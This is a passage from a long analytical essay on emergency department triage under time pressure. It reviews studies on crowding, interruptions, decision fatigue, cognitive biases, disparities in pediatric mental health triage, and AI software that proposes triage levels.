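Doctors are also more likely to admit patients to the hospital when the emergency department is crowded. In the American study, each extra patient in the department raised the odds that a doctor would admit the next one by 0.7%. *The effect of overcrowding in emergency departments on the admission rate* (Jung, Kim and colleagues) found the same increase among 73,776 adults at a hospital in Korea. The odds of admission there were 28% higher in the most crowded third of visits than in the least crowded third.

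Chen and colleagues suggest that busy doctors admit patients when in doubt because it takes less effort than arranging a safe discharge. Doing so lowers the threshold for admission. But doctors make this decision at the end of the visit, with test results in hand, while a nurse at the front desk faces a different choice.

The effect was strongest at level 5, the least urgent, where the odds of admission almost doubled (odds ratio 1.95, compared with 1.22 at level 3). Jung and colleagues had expected it to be strongest among borderline patients at levels 3 and 4. They point out that many level 5 patients had serious long-term illnesses that the Korean scale largely does not take into account. Of the 818 level 5 patients whom staff admitted, about 270 had a history of cancer and about 40 had received transplants.

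Undertriage might also explain the pattern. If nurses put more of these chronically ill patients at level 5 when the department was full, admissions from level 5 would rise even if every doctor kept the same admission threshold. Or nurses may have triaged as before while doctors became more cautious. Nobody checked whether the triage levels or admissions were appropriate, so the study can't separate the two explanations.

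Deaths are more serious than admissions but even harder to trace back to triage. Smith's *Does Crowding Increase Mortality In Low-Acuity Discharged Patients?* (2019) summarises a Swedish study of more than 700,000 patients whom nurses had placed at triage levels 3 to 5 and doctors had sent home. Only 0.09% died within 10 days. After adjustment, the odds of death were 53% higher for patients who came when crowding was in its highest quarter than for those who came when it was in its lowest. If 7 in 10,000 died after visits at the least crowded times, about 11 in 10,000 would die after visits at the most crowded. *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for non-critical patients* (Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues, 2023), a Finnish study, also links crowding to deaths among patients who did not seem critically ill.

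Suppose the nurse assigns the woman with the tight chest to level 3, and she waits five hours, sees a doctor, goes home and dies a week later. The nurse may have chosen the wrong level. The level may have been reasonable but the wait harmed her, or the doctor may have sent her home too readily to free a bed, which is the explanation Smith favours. Or perhaps nobody could have prevented her death. The study would count her death the same way in all four cases.

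Length of stay is no better as a measure of triage error. In the Swedish study, the odds of death were almost six times higher after an eight-hour stay than after a two-hour stay. But *The association between length of stay in the emergency department* explains that length of stay depends on triage priority, blood tests and scans, and how full the hospital's wards are. Patients who are hard to diagnose have more tests and stay longer, and some of them are hard to diagnose because they are seriously ill.

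Another problem is that the study included only patients at levels 3 to 5, and crowding may change who ends up in those levels. If nurses move some level 2 patients down to level 3 when beds are short, the low-acuity group becomes sicker and more of its patients will die. If nurses move borderline patients up instead, as they apparently did in the American study, the group becomes healthier. Thomas Davis, who reviewed Smith's summary, writes that when the department at his own hospital is crowded, older people with abdominal pain and very abnormal vital signs get level 3 instead of level 2 so that nurses can send them back to the waiting room. His comment is only an anecdote, but the undertriage it describes isn't caused by poor judgement.

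There is also some reason to doubt that hurried judgement causes most of these deaths. *Emergency department crowding and mortality* (Wretborn, Wilhelms and Ekelund, 2023) reports that earlier measures of crowding based on staff workload were not associated with higher mortality in Sweden, while the share of occupied beds was. If deaths rose mainly because overworked staff made poor decisions, workload should have predicted them at least as well as bed occupancy did. However, the workload measures had generally worked poorly in Swedish departments, so they may not have captured how hard people were working.

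### Choosing to be quick and being hurried

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can give the same written case to hurried and unhurried doctors and already know the correct diagnosis. ALQahtani and colleagues (2016) did this with residents and found that time pressure made their diagnoses less accurate. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* (Alajaji, Saleh and colleagues, 2022) reports that finding and describes how the experiment created the pressure. After each case, the residents saw a green bar for the cases remaining and a red bar for the time left. The bars always showed them falling behind, however fast they worked, and messages told them they were quick but not quick enough.

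When doctors in an experiment have to name a disease, wrong answers are closer to a loss of discrimination, because the doctors are not setting a threshold for urgency. The 2016 result is therefore the clearest sign here that pressure can damage judgement itself. In a follow-up study, the same group attributed the effect to stress and to the residents considering fewer possible diagnoses. Norman's view that errors come from missing knowledge and not from speed does not fully explain this, because a hurried doctor may know a disease well but fail to think of it in time.

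A wrong diagnosis doesn't always lead to a wrong triage level, though. A nurse who mistakes an aortic dissection for a heart attack will still assign level 2. A nurse who thinks of only one explanation for the woman's tight chest is more likely to make a serious mistake if that explanation is anxiety.

We learn much less about pressure from experiments in which people simply work quickly, because people who control their own pace can save time where it does no harm. Suppose a nurse has ten patients, of whom eight need one minute of thought each and two need six. At her own pace, she spends 20 minutes on them and looks fast on most. If she has only 10 minutes, the eight easy patients still need eight, which leaves one minute for each difficult patient. Halving her total time therefore cuts the time for the difficult patients by five-sixths.

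Comparing a doctor's fast and slow answers can be misleading. Doctors tend to answer quickly when a case is easy, so their fast answers may be more accurate than their slow ones even if hurrying them would cause more errors.

Asking clinicians to work quickly can have little effect on their speed. Alajaji and colleagues gave 78 internal medicine residents 11 written cases and told them to answer as quickly as possible, but did not enforce this. Residents who were not interrupted took an average of 505 seconds per case. In a later experiment, emergency medicine residents worked on the same cases with the false progress bars, and the comparable group took 82 seconds.

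Alajaji and colleagues published scores that suggest hurried residents were less accurate than unhurried ones, although they say that the residents in all their experiments performed at a similar level once the different scoring is taken into account. The unhurried residents averaged 0.95 on a scale that gave 2 points for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a partly correct one. The hurried residents averaged 0.40 on a more generous scale that gave 1 point for either. On that second scale, the unhurried residents would have averaged at least 0.475, and possibly much more. This difference is consistent with pressure lowering accuracy, but it is weak evidence because the two groups came from different specialties and were not randomly assigned.

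### Interruptions

Alajaji and colleagues designed their experiments to test interruptions, another common form of pressure in emergency departments. They cite research in which emergency physicians were interrupted almost 10 times an hour.

In their first experiment, 42 residents diagnosed eight cases. In every second case, half of the residents had to stop after 15 seconds of reading to solve a word puzzle, and could then read the case again from the start. The interruptions made no clear difference. The second experiment, with the 78 residents, was more realistic. After reading the patient's history, the interrupted group had to answer a question from a colleague, such as an intern who was unsure about another patient's kidney failure. They then saw the examination and test results but could not go back to the history. The third experiment added the false progress bars for everyone.

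| Experiment | Accuracy with interruptions | Accuracy without interruptions | Seconds per case with interruptions | Seconds per case without interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 42 residents (scored 0 to 2) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 388 | 319 |
| Questions from colleagues, 78 residents (scored 0 to 2) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 699 | 505 |
| Questions and time pressure, 30 residents (scored 0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.37 | 98 | 82 |

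None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, and two of the three favoured the interrupted group. In an earlier experiment, Monteiro and colleagues (2015) also found that interruptions slowed doctors down without making them less accurate. In a simulation in *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, emergency physicians had to stop listening to a medical student and check an ECG for a heart attack. Switching tasks did not affect how accurately they read it.

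These results make a large loss of discrimination less likely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. In the experiment with 78 residents, interruptions could have lowered accuracy by up to about 0.15 points, or a sixth of the average score, without the researchers detecting it (calculated from the published figures). The residents also worked alone at a computer, with the important facts already written out. An interrupted triage nurse may forget to ask the next question, and written cases can't reproduce that mistake.

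Delay was the more consistent effect. The interrupted residents were slower in all three experiments, although the result was clear only in the second, where they took 38% longer per case. In the queue described earlier, with one nurse and 10 arrivals an hour, a similar delay would lengthen the average assessment from 4 minutes to 5.5 and the average wait from 8 minutes to an hour. So even if interruptions don't impair a nurse's judgement, they may create the pressure that leads her to cut the next assessment short.

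Observations in real departments are less reassuring. In *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions*, Westbrook, Raban and colleagues (2018) found that errors rose with interruptions, multitasking and fatigue. The researchers shadowed 36 doctors for 120 hours, and a pharmacist checked their medication orders, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. The same organisation's *Interruptions in the ED* (2018) reports that physicians who had slept less than usual made errors at about 16 times the normal rate, while those with a better working memory made fewer. With only 36 doctors, the estimate for sleep may be far from the true value.

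A prescribing error differs from a misjudgement of urgency because a doctor who writes the wrong dose may know the right one and lose track while typing. The study therefore shows neither a different threshold nor poorer discrimination. It also can't prove that interruptions caused the errors, since doctors may be interrupted most when their patients are sickest and their prescriptions most complicated. Triage nurses can make similar slips in their own routine tasks. For example, a nurse who enters one patient's heart rate in another patient's record could send the wrong person to the waiting room.

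*Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, a systematic review, also found that several studies linked interruptions to higher mental workload, delays and poorer situational awareness, but only one reported more errors. The interruptions happened during triage, handovers, medication tasks and paperwork.

### Calls since the last break

Pressure may also build up over a shift. Decision fatigue is the supposed tendency to choose easier or safer options after a long run of decisions. The best-known example comes from parole judges, who granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, then returned to about 65% after a break. Later analyses suggested that the order of the cases could explain some or all of that pattern.

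Nurses on telephone helplines offer a better test, because they don't choose which caller comes next. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, Allan, Johnston and colleagues (2019) studied 3,948 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's national medical helpline. They counted a decision as cautious if the nurse arranged for the caller to see or speak to another health professional within 12 hours. The odds of a cautious decision rose by 5.5% with each call since the last break. In their model, the share of cautious decisions rose from 75.4% just after a break to 82.0% just before the next one. The total number of calls since the start of the shift made no difference.

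This looks like a threshold that falls between breaks and returns to its old level after each one, which would mean fewer missed emergencies and more unnecessary appointments. Allan and colleagues had no information about what the callers said, so they could not tell whether the later decisions were less appropriate. The study also does not test how well clinicians distinguished urgent calls from non-urgent ones.

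Even the change in threshold is uncertain, because when the helpline was busy, staff put urgent calls through at once and had nurses ring the less urgent callers back later. The researchers left those return calls out of the analysis. They also counted any gap of 15 minutes between calls as a break, and such gaps must be rarer during busy periods. A nurse on her eighth call in a row was therefore more likely to be working through a busy period, when the callers included in the analysis were more seriously ill. She would send more of them to a doctor even if her judgement had not changed. Allan and colleagues adjusted for the hour of the day, which removes only the predictable part of this problem.

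A larger Swedish study mostly avoids this problem. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They compared nurses on a national helpline between 1 pm and 5 pm, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups took callers from the same queue, practically at random, so any difference in their decisions should come from the nurses.

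The researchers looked for two signs of fatigue. Tired nurses might give higher urgency ratings, as in Scotland, or they might rely more on their personal default, the rating each nurse gave most often for that type of complaint. A nurse who usually tells callers with back pain to wait might do so more readily at the end of a shift. The second sign comes close to testing whether strain makes nurses decide by familiar type.

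Neither sign appeared clearly. In 9,648 calls during the overlap, the morning nurses rated urgency 0.07 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. Their odds of choosing their default were 7% higher, a difference well within the range of chance. When Andersson and colleagues compared calls just before a break with calls just after it, both differences went slightly in the opposite direction.

They report that the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had one. That figure overstates the evidence against an effect, because their calculation allowed in advance for enormous effects, which makes any small effect look unlikely by comparison. The estimated effects are a better guide. In the comparison around breaks, the data are consistent with a rise in urgency of at most about 0.02 standard deviations, while the Scottish rise between breaks corresponds to roughly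 0.2 on the same scale. The two studies measured somewhat different things, but an effect as large as the Scottish one should have been visible.

In the Swedish data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to more calls later in the day, but fatigue did not explain the rise. The share was 14.8% at around 8 am, 19.3% at around 6 pm and 21.1% at around midnight. The pattern disappeared when the researchers compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day. Local clinics close in the evening and different people call at night, so a study that ignored the time of day could easily mistake these changes for nurses becoming more cautious as they tire.

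The nurses on this helpline had a computer system that suggested questions about each symptom, and an average of four or five minutes between calls. A triage nurse with a corridor full of patients may have neither. Andersson and colleagues also measured which ratings the nurses gave, not whether the ratings were right. A tired nurse who told a caller with a heart attack to wait and sent a caller with a pulled muscle to hospital would have the same average rating as a fresh nurse who did the reverse.

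## Which patients do the shortcuts miss?

A nurse who assumes that a familiar complaint has its usual cause will be right about most patients but will miss the few who have something else. An average error rate doesn't show who those patients are. To find them, researchers look for something that changes a clinician's decision without changing the patient's risk, such as a diagnosis mentioned in the triage note or the patient's fortieth birthday. Most of this research is about doctors deciding whom to test, so it applies only indirectly to nurses assigning triage levels.

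### A diagnosis in the triage note

A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs, can kill. It can cause shortness of breath in someone with heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly, though the obvious explanation is that the heart failure has got worse. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) examined whether doctors are slower to look for a clot in these patients when the triage nurse has already written down heart failure. That would be anchoring, giving too much weight to the first piece of information received.

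The researchers used records of 108,019 visits to 104 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and had come in short of breath. In 4.1% of visits, or about 4,400, the nurse had mentioned heart failure in the reason for the visit, which doctors could read before they saw the patient. The researchers compared these with other visits to the same doctor, and adjusted for the severity of the heart failure and for signs of clot risk, such as an earlier clot, recent surgery, cancer or a fast heart rate.

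| Adjusted result | Heart failure not in the note | Heart failure in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for a lung clot | 13.4% | 8.8% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 74.9 minutes | 90.4 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for heart failure | 71.1% | 78.0% |
| Doctor found a clot during the visit | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| Clot found during the visit or within 30 days | 1.1% | 1.2% |

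The last row helps distinguish anchoring from sound judgement. If nurses wrote "heart failure" mainly for patients who were unlikely to have a clot, doctors would be right to test fewer of them, and fewer clots should have been found in the following month, but the rates barely differed. The confidence interval includes a clot rate about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure, but doctors tested about a third fewer of these patients. Lower risk is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop in testing, although even a small difference in risk can move many borderline patients below a doctor's threshold for testing.

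We know less about how many diagnoses came late. Before adjustment, doctors found a clot during the visit in about two of the 4,400 patients whose notes mentioned heart failure, compared with about 11 expected from the rate among the other patients. Ly and colleagues also assume that any clot found within 30 days was already there at the visit, but some may have formed later, perhaps during a hospital stay. The patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had more severe heart failure. If they developed more clots after the visit, the 30-day count could hide a lower risk of having a clot on arrival.

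Ly and colleagues raise another explanation that they can't rule out. A patient who has had several bouts of heart failure may tell the nurse that it has flared up again, and then tell the doctor the same thing. In that case the patient, rather than the nurse's note, influenced the doctor. The doctor would still be giving too much weight to an early suggestion that had no clear connection with the risk of a clot. But the researchers' proposed remedy of showing doctors the patient's symptoms instead of a diagnosis would do little good if the patient repeats the diagnosis at the bedside.

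The study did not establish whether the delays harmed anyone, but it suggests that a nurse's hasty impression can affect a patient even when the triage level is right. If the nurse puts the woman with the tight chest at level 2 but writes "anxiety attack" in the note, the doctor may see her promptly and still start with the wrong diagnosis in mind.

### The last case and the fortieth birthday

Doctors' recent patients can also affect their judgment through the availability heuristic, which is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, looked for this effect in 416,720 visits for shortness of breath to the same group of hospitals. On average, the 7,370 doctors tested 9.0% of these patients for a lung clot. In the 10 days after diagnosing a clot, a doctor's testing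 rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the 10 days before, or about one extra test for every 70 patients.

One patient's clot has almost no bearing on the next patient's risk, so a doctor weighing only the facts of each case should not have started testing more after finding one. Ly compared each doctor with the same doctor at another time, which rules out differences in training or habit between doctors. The patients seen after the diagnosis were no older and had no more measurable risk factors for clots. Doctors did not test for clots more often after diagnosing a collapsed lung. They also did not order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing a clot, so they were not ordering more of everything. Fear of lawsuits is also an unlikely reason, because patients cannot sue these doctors for malpractice in civil court.

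It is harder to say which patients lost out. If doctors normally test too few people, patients are at risk when their doctor hasn't seen a clot recently, and a new case briefly corrects the problem. If doctors already test enough, the extra tests are unnecessary. Ly couldn't use the share of tests that found a clot to tell which was true. The comparison period contained no clot diagnoses by definition, so that share would have risen afterwards whatever the doctors did. He found no clear increase in testing after the first 10 days, but the later estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

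Age can have a similar effect. Marginal Revolution's *Left Digit Bias in Medicine*, a review of a book by Jena and Worsham, reports that the economist Stephen Coussens analyzed more than five million patient records and found that doctors were almost 10% more likely to test patients just over 40 for a heart attack than patients just under 40. If they tested 20 of every 100 patients just under 40, for example, they would test almost 22 of every 100 just over 40. PBS's *How the psychology of a $4.99 price tag* dates the finding to 2017 and describes the tests as blood tests for heart disease.

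The risk of a heart attack rises gradually with age, and people just under and just over 40 should be alike in everything else, including things no record contains. A sudden jump in testing at 40 must therefore come from how clinicians use a patient's age. This comparison is cleaner than the one based on triage notes, where patients with and without the label differed in other ways. But the jump alone doesn't show whether doctors test too few people of 39 or too many of 40. Doctors might also be following a written protocol that starts at 40, in which case the shortcut comes from the protocol rather than their own judgement.

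### High risk without the typical symptom

To identify patients whom doctors should have tested but didn't, researchers need to know what happened to untested patients. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large American teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. They trained an algorithm to estimate each patient's risk of a blocked heart artery from 16,405 pieces of information available at the start of the visit. They compared these estimates with the doctors' decisions to order a stress test (which checks how the heart copes with exertion) or a catheterisation. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the group that the algorithm rated highest-risk.

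A doctor who disagrees with an algorithm may have information the algorithm doesn't, such as how the patient looks. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that this was often the case. When they added ECG recordings, which the original algorithm lacked, the estimated risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients whose ECGs they had. They therefore checked whether the untested patients came to harm instead of counting disagreement as error.

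Of the untested patients in the highest-risk group, 15.6% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or received a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of these outcomes reaches 2%. This group made up only 0.15% of all untested patients, but somewhat lower-risk groups also exceeded 2%.

Doctors seem to have overlooked some high-risk patients. Among those who had neither the heart tests nor an ECG, 4.3% came to harm within 30 days. If the doctors had seen the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment, they should still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless and would guide other care.

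The study also used differences between shifts as a natural experiment, since some shifts sent more patients for testing than others and patients did not choose their shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suspected that triage nurses caused part of this variation, since one nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor, while another may put it down to the weather. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most had a death rate over the next year about 2.6 percentage points lower than those who arrived on the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third. The researchers found no clear benefit for patients overall. This is good evidence that some high-risk patients needed a test they did not get, provided that the shifts did not also differ in other care that helped these patients.

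The doctors' choices looked like those of someone using a much simpler picture of risk than the best one available, which helps to explain whom they missed. Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of simple statistical models that used more and more of the available data. The model that best predicted whether a test would find a treatable blockage used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whether the doctor would order a test used only 49. The extra information about risk in the larger model helped to predict who had a blockage but not whom the doctors tested. This doesn't mean that doctors weigh exactly 49 facts.

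Doctors mostly gave sensible weight to the facts they used, but they gave too much to chest pain. Among patients with the same estimated risk, those with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test. Doctors also gave too much weight to other complaints typical of a heart attack, and too little to earlier laboratory results and vital signs. They therefore missed patients whose risk was clearer from their medical history than from what they told the nurse. A woman with a blocked artery would probably get a test if she reported a tight chest, but might not if she mentioned only tiredness.

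Mullainathan and Obermeyer also ranked patients by how far typical symptoms overstated or understated their total risk. They report that 99.4% of the high-risk untested patients were in the fifth whose symptoms understated it most. This result largely follows from how the ranking is calculated. It subtracts a patient's total risk from the risk that the symptoms alone suggest, so almost anyone at very high risk will end up in that fifth.

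The fast-and-frugal tree from the Michigan hospital could also miss high-risk patients whose main complaint was not chest pain. A short rule can do well overall and still consistently miss one type of patient.

Doctors at the American teaching hospital tested women slightly more often than their estimated risk justified, which seems to contradict the usual warning that clinicians overlook heart disease in women. But the algorithm learned to estimate risk from records of which tested patients later had a blocked artery opened or bypassed, so it would have underestimated women's risk if cardiologists were less willing to give women these procedures. Doctors also tested older patients slightly more than their estimated risk justified, and Hispanic patients slightly less.

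The shifts that tested the fewest people are also relevant to work under pressure. We might hope that staff who cut back on testing would drop the least useful tests.

| | Lowest-risk patients tested | Highest-risk patients tested |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that tested most | 3.0% | 32.3% |
| Shifts that tested least | 0.4% | 5.8% |

On both kinds of shift, the odds that a highest-risk patient got a test were about 15 times the odds for a lowest-risk patient (calculated from these rates). The shifts differed in how readily staff tested, but hardly at all in how well staff distinguished high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Staff who tested less avoided some wasteful tests, but they also missed most of the people who needed one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer grouped the shifts by testing rate, not by number of patients, so we cannot assume that the low-testing shifts were the crowded ones.

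### Children in a mental health crisis

Shortcuts can also work against whole groups of patients, but a gap between groups doesn't prove that clinicians are stereotyping. Suppose a boy whose parents speak only Spanish comes in after taking an overdose, and the nurse gives him level 4. The nurse may have stereotyped him, hearing about the overdose but assuming from the kind of boy he seemed to be that he only wanted attention. Or the nurse may never have learned about the overdose because nobody called an interpreter. Or the nurse may have understood everything, but the triage scale gave poor guidance for a child who was physically well and at risk of harming himself.

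Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, found signs of all three. They examined 78,411 visits to 15 American emergency departments between 2021 and 2023 by children aged 5 to 17 with mental or behavioural health problems. Nurses assigned the appropriate level in 34.4% of the 74,564 visits with enough data, overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%.

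The high rate of overtriage is mostly due to the scale and to how the researchers had to measure overtriage. The ESI recommends level 2 for a child who is a danger to themselves or others. The records did not include that danger, so Hoffmann and colleagues judged level 2 by vital signs, pain, alertness and emergency drugs. A girl who tells the nurse she plans to kill herself that night should get level 2, but she counts as overtriaged if her vital signs are normal and she needs no emergency drugs. Suicide or self-injury was the main diagnosis in 22.8% of the visits, so there may have been many such children.

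A national survey also suggests that the ESI suits children with behavioural health problems badly. In *Association Between Triage Score and Resource Use for Children*, Foster, Ormseth and colleagues (2026) found that 32.1% of these children at levels 4 and 5 used more than one kind of resource, compared with 15.6% of other children at those levels. Triage level also had no clear relationship with how soon a clinician saw the child, although the sample contained only 504 behavioural health visits. The ESI does not count constant one-to-one observation as a resource, even though it can occupy a member of staff for hours. Hoffmann and colleagues point to the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale as an alternative because it describes the symptoms and behaviour that belong at each of its five levels.

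Stereotypes can also have more influence when a triage scale doesn't separate patients well. *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale* warns that staff may make more subjective decisions when most children are assigned to level 2.

### Stereotype or missing information?

Hoffmann and colleagues found differences between groups after adjusting for hospital, arrival time and other details of the visit. Their odds ratios compare each kind of error with appropriate triage. In the table, "Black" and "White" exclude Hispanic children.

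| Group and comparison | Overtriage, adjusted odds ratio | Undertriage, adjusted odds ratio | Share of visits undertriaged, before adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black children, compared with White | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.3% and 8.5% |
| Families preferring Spanish, compared with English | 0.90 | 1.31 | 10.4% and 8.3% |
| Children aged 5–9, compared with 10–14 | 4.43 | 1.97 | 6.5% and 8.6% |

These ratios can easily mislead, as the last row shows. Nurses undertriaged a smaller share of the younger children, yet the odds ratio for undertriage is almost 2. This is because the ratio compares undertriage with appropriate triage, and only 12.4% of the younger children were in the appropriate group, since 81.2% counted as overtriaged.

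Black and Hispanic children had slightly lower raw rates of undertriage than White children. Their odds of undertriage were higher only after adjustment, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.46 for Hispanic children. Perhaps these children more often went to hospitals where undertriage was rare for everybody, but were undertriaged more often than White children at the same hospital. That would be a real disadvantage, but the evidence for it depends on the adjustments being right.

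Nurses overtriaged and undertriaged Black children more often, which looks more like difficulty telling how urgent their cases were than a different threshold for urgency. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that clinicians may see Black children as older or more aggressive than they are. This stereotype could explain why nurses overtriaged more Black children, but not why they also undertriaged more.

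Children whose families preferred Spanish were undertriaged more often and overtriaged less often, as we would expect if nurses heard less about the danger the children were in. Hoffmann and colleagues note that emergency clinicians often fail to use professional interpreters, so poor communication is a plausible cause. But the same pattern would appear if stereotypes led nurses to set a higher threshold for rating these children as urgent. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the gap disappears when an interpreter is present.

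Bias after triage could also create some of these differences. The reference standard counts a child at level 3 or below as undertriaged if staff later gave the child an injection to calm them. If staff sedate Black children more readily than White children who behave the same way, more Black children will be counted as undertriaged, even if the triage nurse judged every child correctly.

Ordering fewer tests for one group can have the opposite effect and hide undertriage. According to *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage*, doctors tend to order fewer CT scans and other investigations for patients from racial and ethnic minorities. The Kaiser rule, which relied partly on counts of tests, showed a higher risk of undertriage for Black adults. If doctors there ordered too few tests for Black patients, the rule would have missed some of their undertriage, and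 the true gap would be wider.

The same source reports that several studies found Black and Hispanic patients received lower urgency levels than White patients with the same main complaint, such as abdominal pain. Matching patients by complaint is a weak test, because abdominal pain can come from indigestion or a ruptured appendix. *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* also notes that the ESI has relatively few objective criteria, which leaves nurses considerable latitude.

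If that latitude matters, the gaps should be widest where nurses have to use the most judgement. *Racial/Ethnic differences in emergency department triage assignment among visits for substance use* found that Black patients had lower odds of an urgent level than White patients, with the biggest differences among levels 2, 3 and 4. Those levels leave more to judgement than level 1, which often depends on objective signs. This suggests that nurses' interpretation contributes to the gap, but it doesn't show whether they misunderstand patients or stereotype them, because both would cause errors mostly at levels 2 to 4.

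An experiment can separate the two by giving clinicians the same written case and changing only the patient's race. *Racial Differences in Opiate Administration for Pain Relief* reports such an experiment on chronic low back pain, which also varied how much else the doctors had to keep in mind. Male doctors were more likely to prescribe opioids to White men when their mental load was heavy, and to Black men when it was light. So race affected their decisions even though the facts were identical. But female doctors showed the reverse pattern, which nobody has explained, and choosing a painkiller for long-term back pain is a different task from judging who can wait.

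### Do the shortcuts grow with patient volume?

These studies show that clinicians take shortcuts in ordinary practice, but none shows that they rely on them more when more patients arrive. The results on triage notes, recent clots, the age of 40 and chest pain all combine busy hours with quiet ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues published error rates by the number of arrivals in the same hour, relative to what was normal for that hospital. Undertriage fell from 10.7% in the quietest hours to 8.1% in the busiest, and overtriage rose from 48.1% to 57.8%. Nurses put about 84% of the children at level 1 or 2 whatever the volume (calculated from the published counts), so the children or their later treatment must have differed between quiet and busy hours. The nurses don't seem to have become more cautious when it was busy, unlike those at the American hospital in Chen's study, who apparently did.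 Pressure is also less likely to change a nurse's decision when a recommendation sends most of these children to level 2. The researchers adjusted for volume when they compared groups, but did not test whether the gaps between groups widened in busy hours.

The most direct evidence linking crowding to stereotypes concerns doctors' attitudes rather than their decisions. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a review, describes a study in which emergency doctors took a computer-based implicit association test before and after a shift. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with good or bad words. Racial bias on the test rose more when crowding was worse and doctors had more patients. A doctor's score does not show how that doctor would treat a particular patient, and the study did not examine triage levels.

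Researchers could test this directly by repeating the comparison of triage notes separately for crowded and quiet hours. If pressure strengthens anchoring, the words "heart failure" should reduce testing for clots more when the department is full. The 4,400 visits with that label included about 360 clot tests, perhaps enough to detect a large difference. But only about 44 of the patients with that label had a clot diagnosed within 30 days, too few to show whether the label predicted risk equally well in busy and quiet hours. So even if testing fell more in busy hours, that could still be sound judgement.

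## What happens when software proposes the triage level?

The doctors in the heart failure study could read a nurse's suggestion before they saw the patient. In some departments, nurses now get a suggestion too. Software uses the details they enter to propose a triage level before they record their own. The suggestion may alert them to a danger they overlooked or reassure them about a patient they should worry about.

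### From the patient's details to a level

Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in one health system in the northeastern United States introduced software that proposes a triage level. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) lists the software's inputs as the patient's age and sex, means of arrival, main complaint, current medical problems and five vital signs. A statistical model uses these to estimate the probabilities of critical care (death in the hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to the hospital.

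Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) identifies the model as a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of questions, such as whether the heart rate is above 110. A computer builds the trees from different random samples of past visits and combines all their results to produce the estimate for a new patient. No nurse could retrace all the trees, though a doctor in Michigan could follow the three-question tree for chest pain from memory.

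Someone has to choose the cut-offs, or thresholds, that turn a probability into a level. This tool proposes level 1 or 2 when the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough. For everyone else, the probability of admission decides between levels 3, 4 and 5. Suppose the cut-off for level 2 is a 3% chance of critical care, and the model gives the woman with the tight chest a 2% chance of critical care and a 20% chance of admission. The software proposes level 3. If the hospital lowers the cut-off to 1.5%, the software proposes level 2 for her and for every other patient whose risk lies between 1.5% and 3%. Moving the cut-off doesn't improve the model's discrimination.

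The proposed levels also don't mean quite the same thing as the ESI's. The ESI puts a man with a kidney stone and pain of 10 out of 10 at level 2. The software may well propose level 4, because pain scores aren't among the model's inputs and he will probably go home the same day. The model doesn't receive the woman's two days of tiredness either, unless the nurse enters tiredness as the main complaint.

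Models of this kind rank patients fairly well. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of adults and found an AUC of 0.874 for critical illness or deterioration. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the model's AUC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than the alternative's. As in Bonn, though, the AUC doesn't show how many patients a department would miss. Ashour and El-Banna estimate that, per 10,000 visits, software could prevent 12 to 38 missed critical illnesses and add 45 to 120 false alarms. They calculated those numbers using assumed cut-offs, and no department has observed them.

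At six emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, triage nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with a model's for 46,912 visits in September and October 2024. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that the nurses identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and the model 70.8%. Of the patients who were not admitted, the nurses correctly identified 85.7% and the model about 89%, judging by the published accuracy figures. The model therefore found more of the admitted patients while raising fewer false alarms. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's brought no improvement. However, admission is only a rough guide to how urgently a patient needs care.

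### When the nurse sees the proposal

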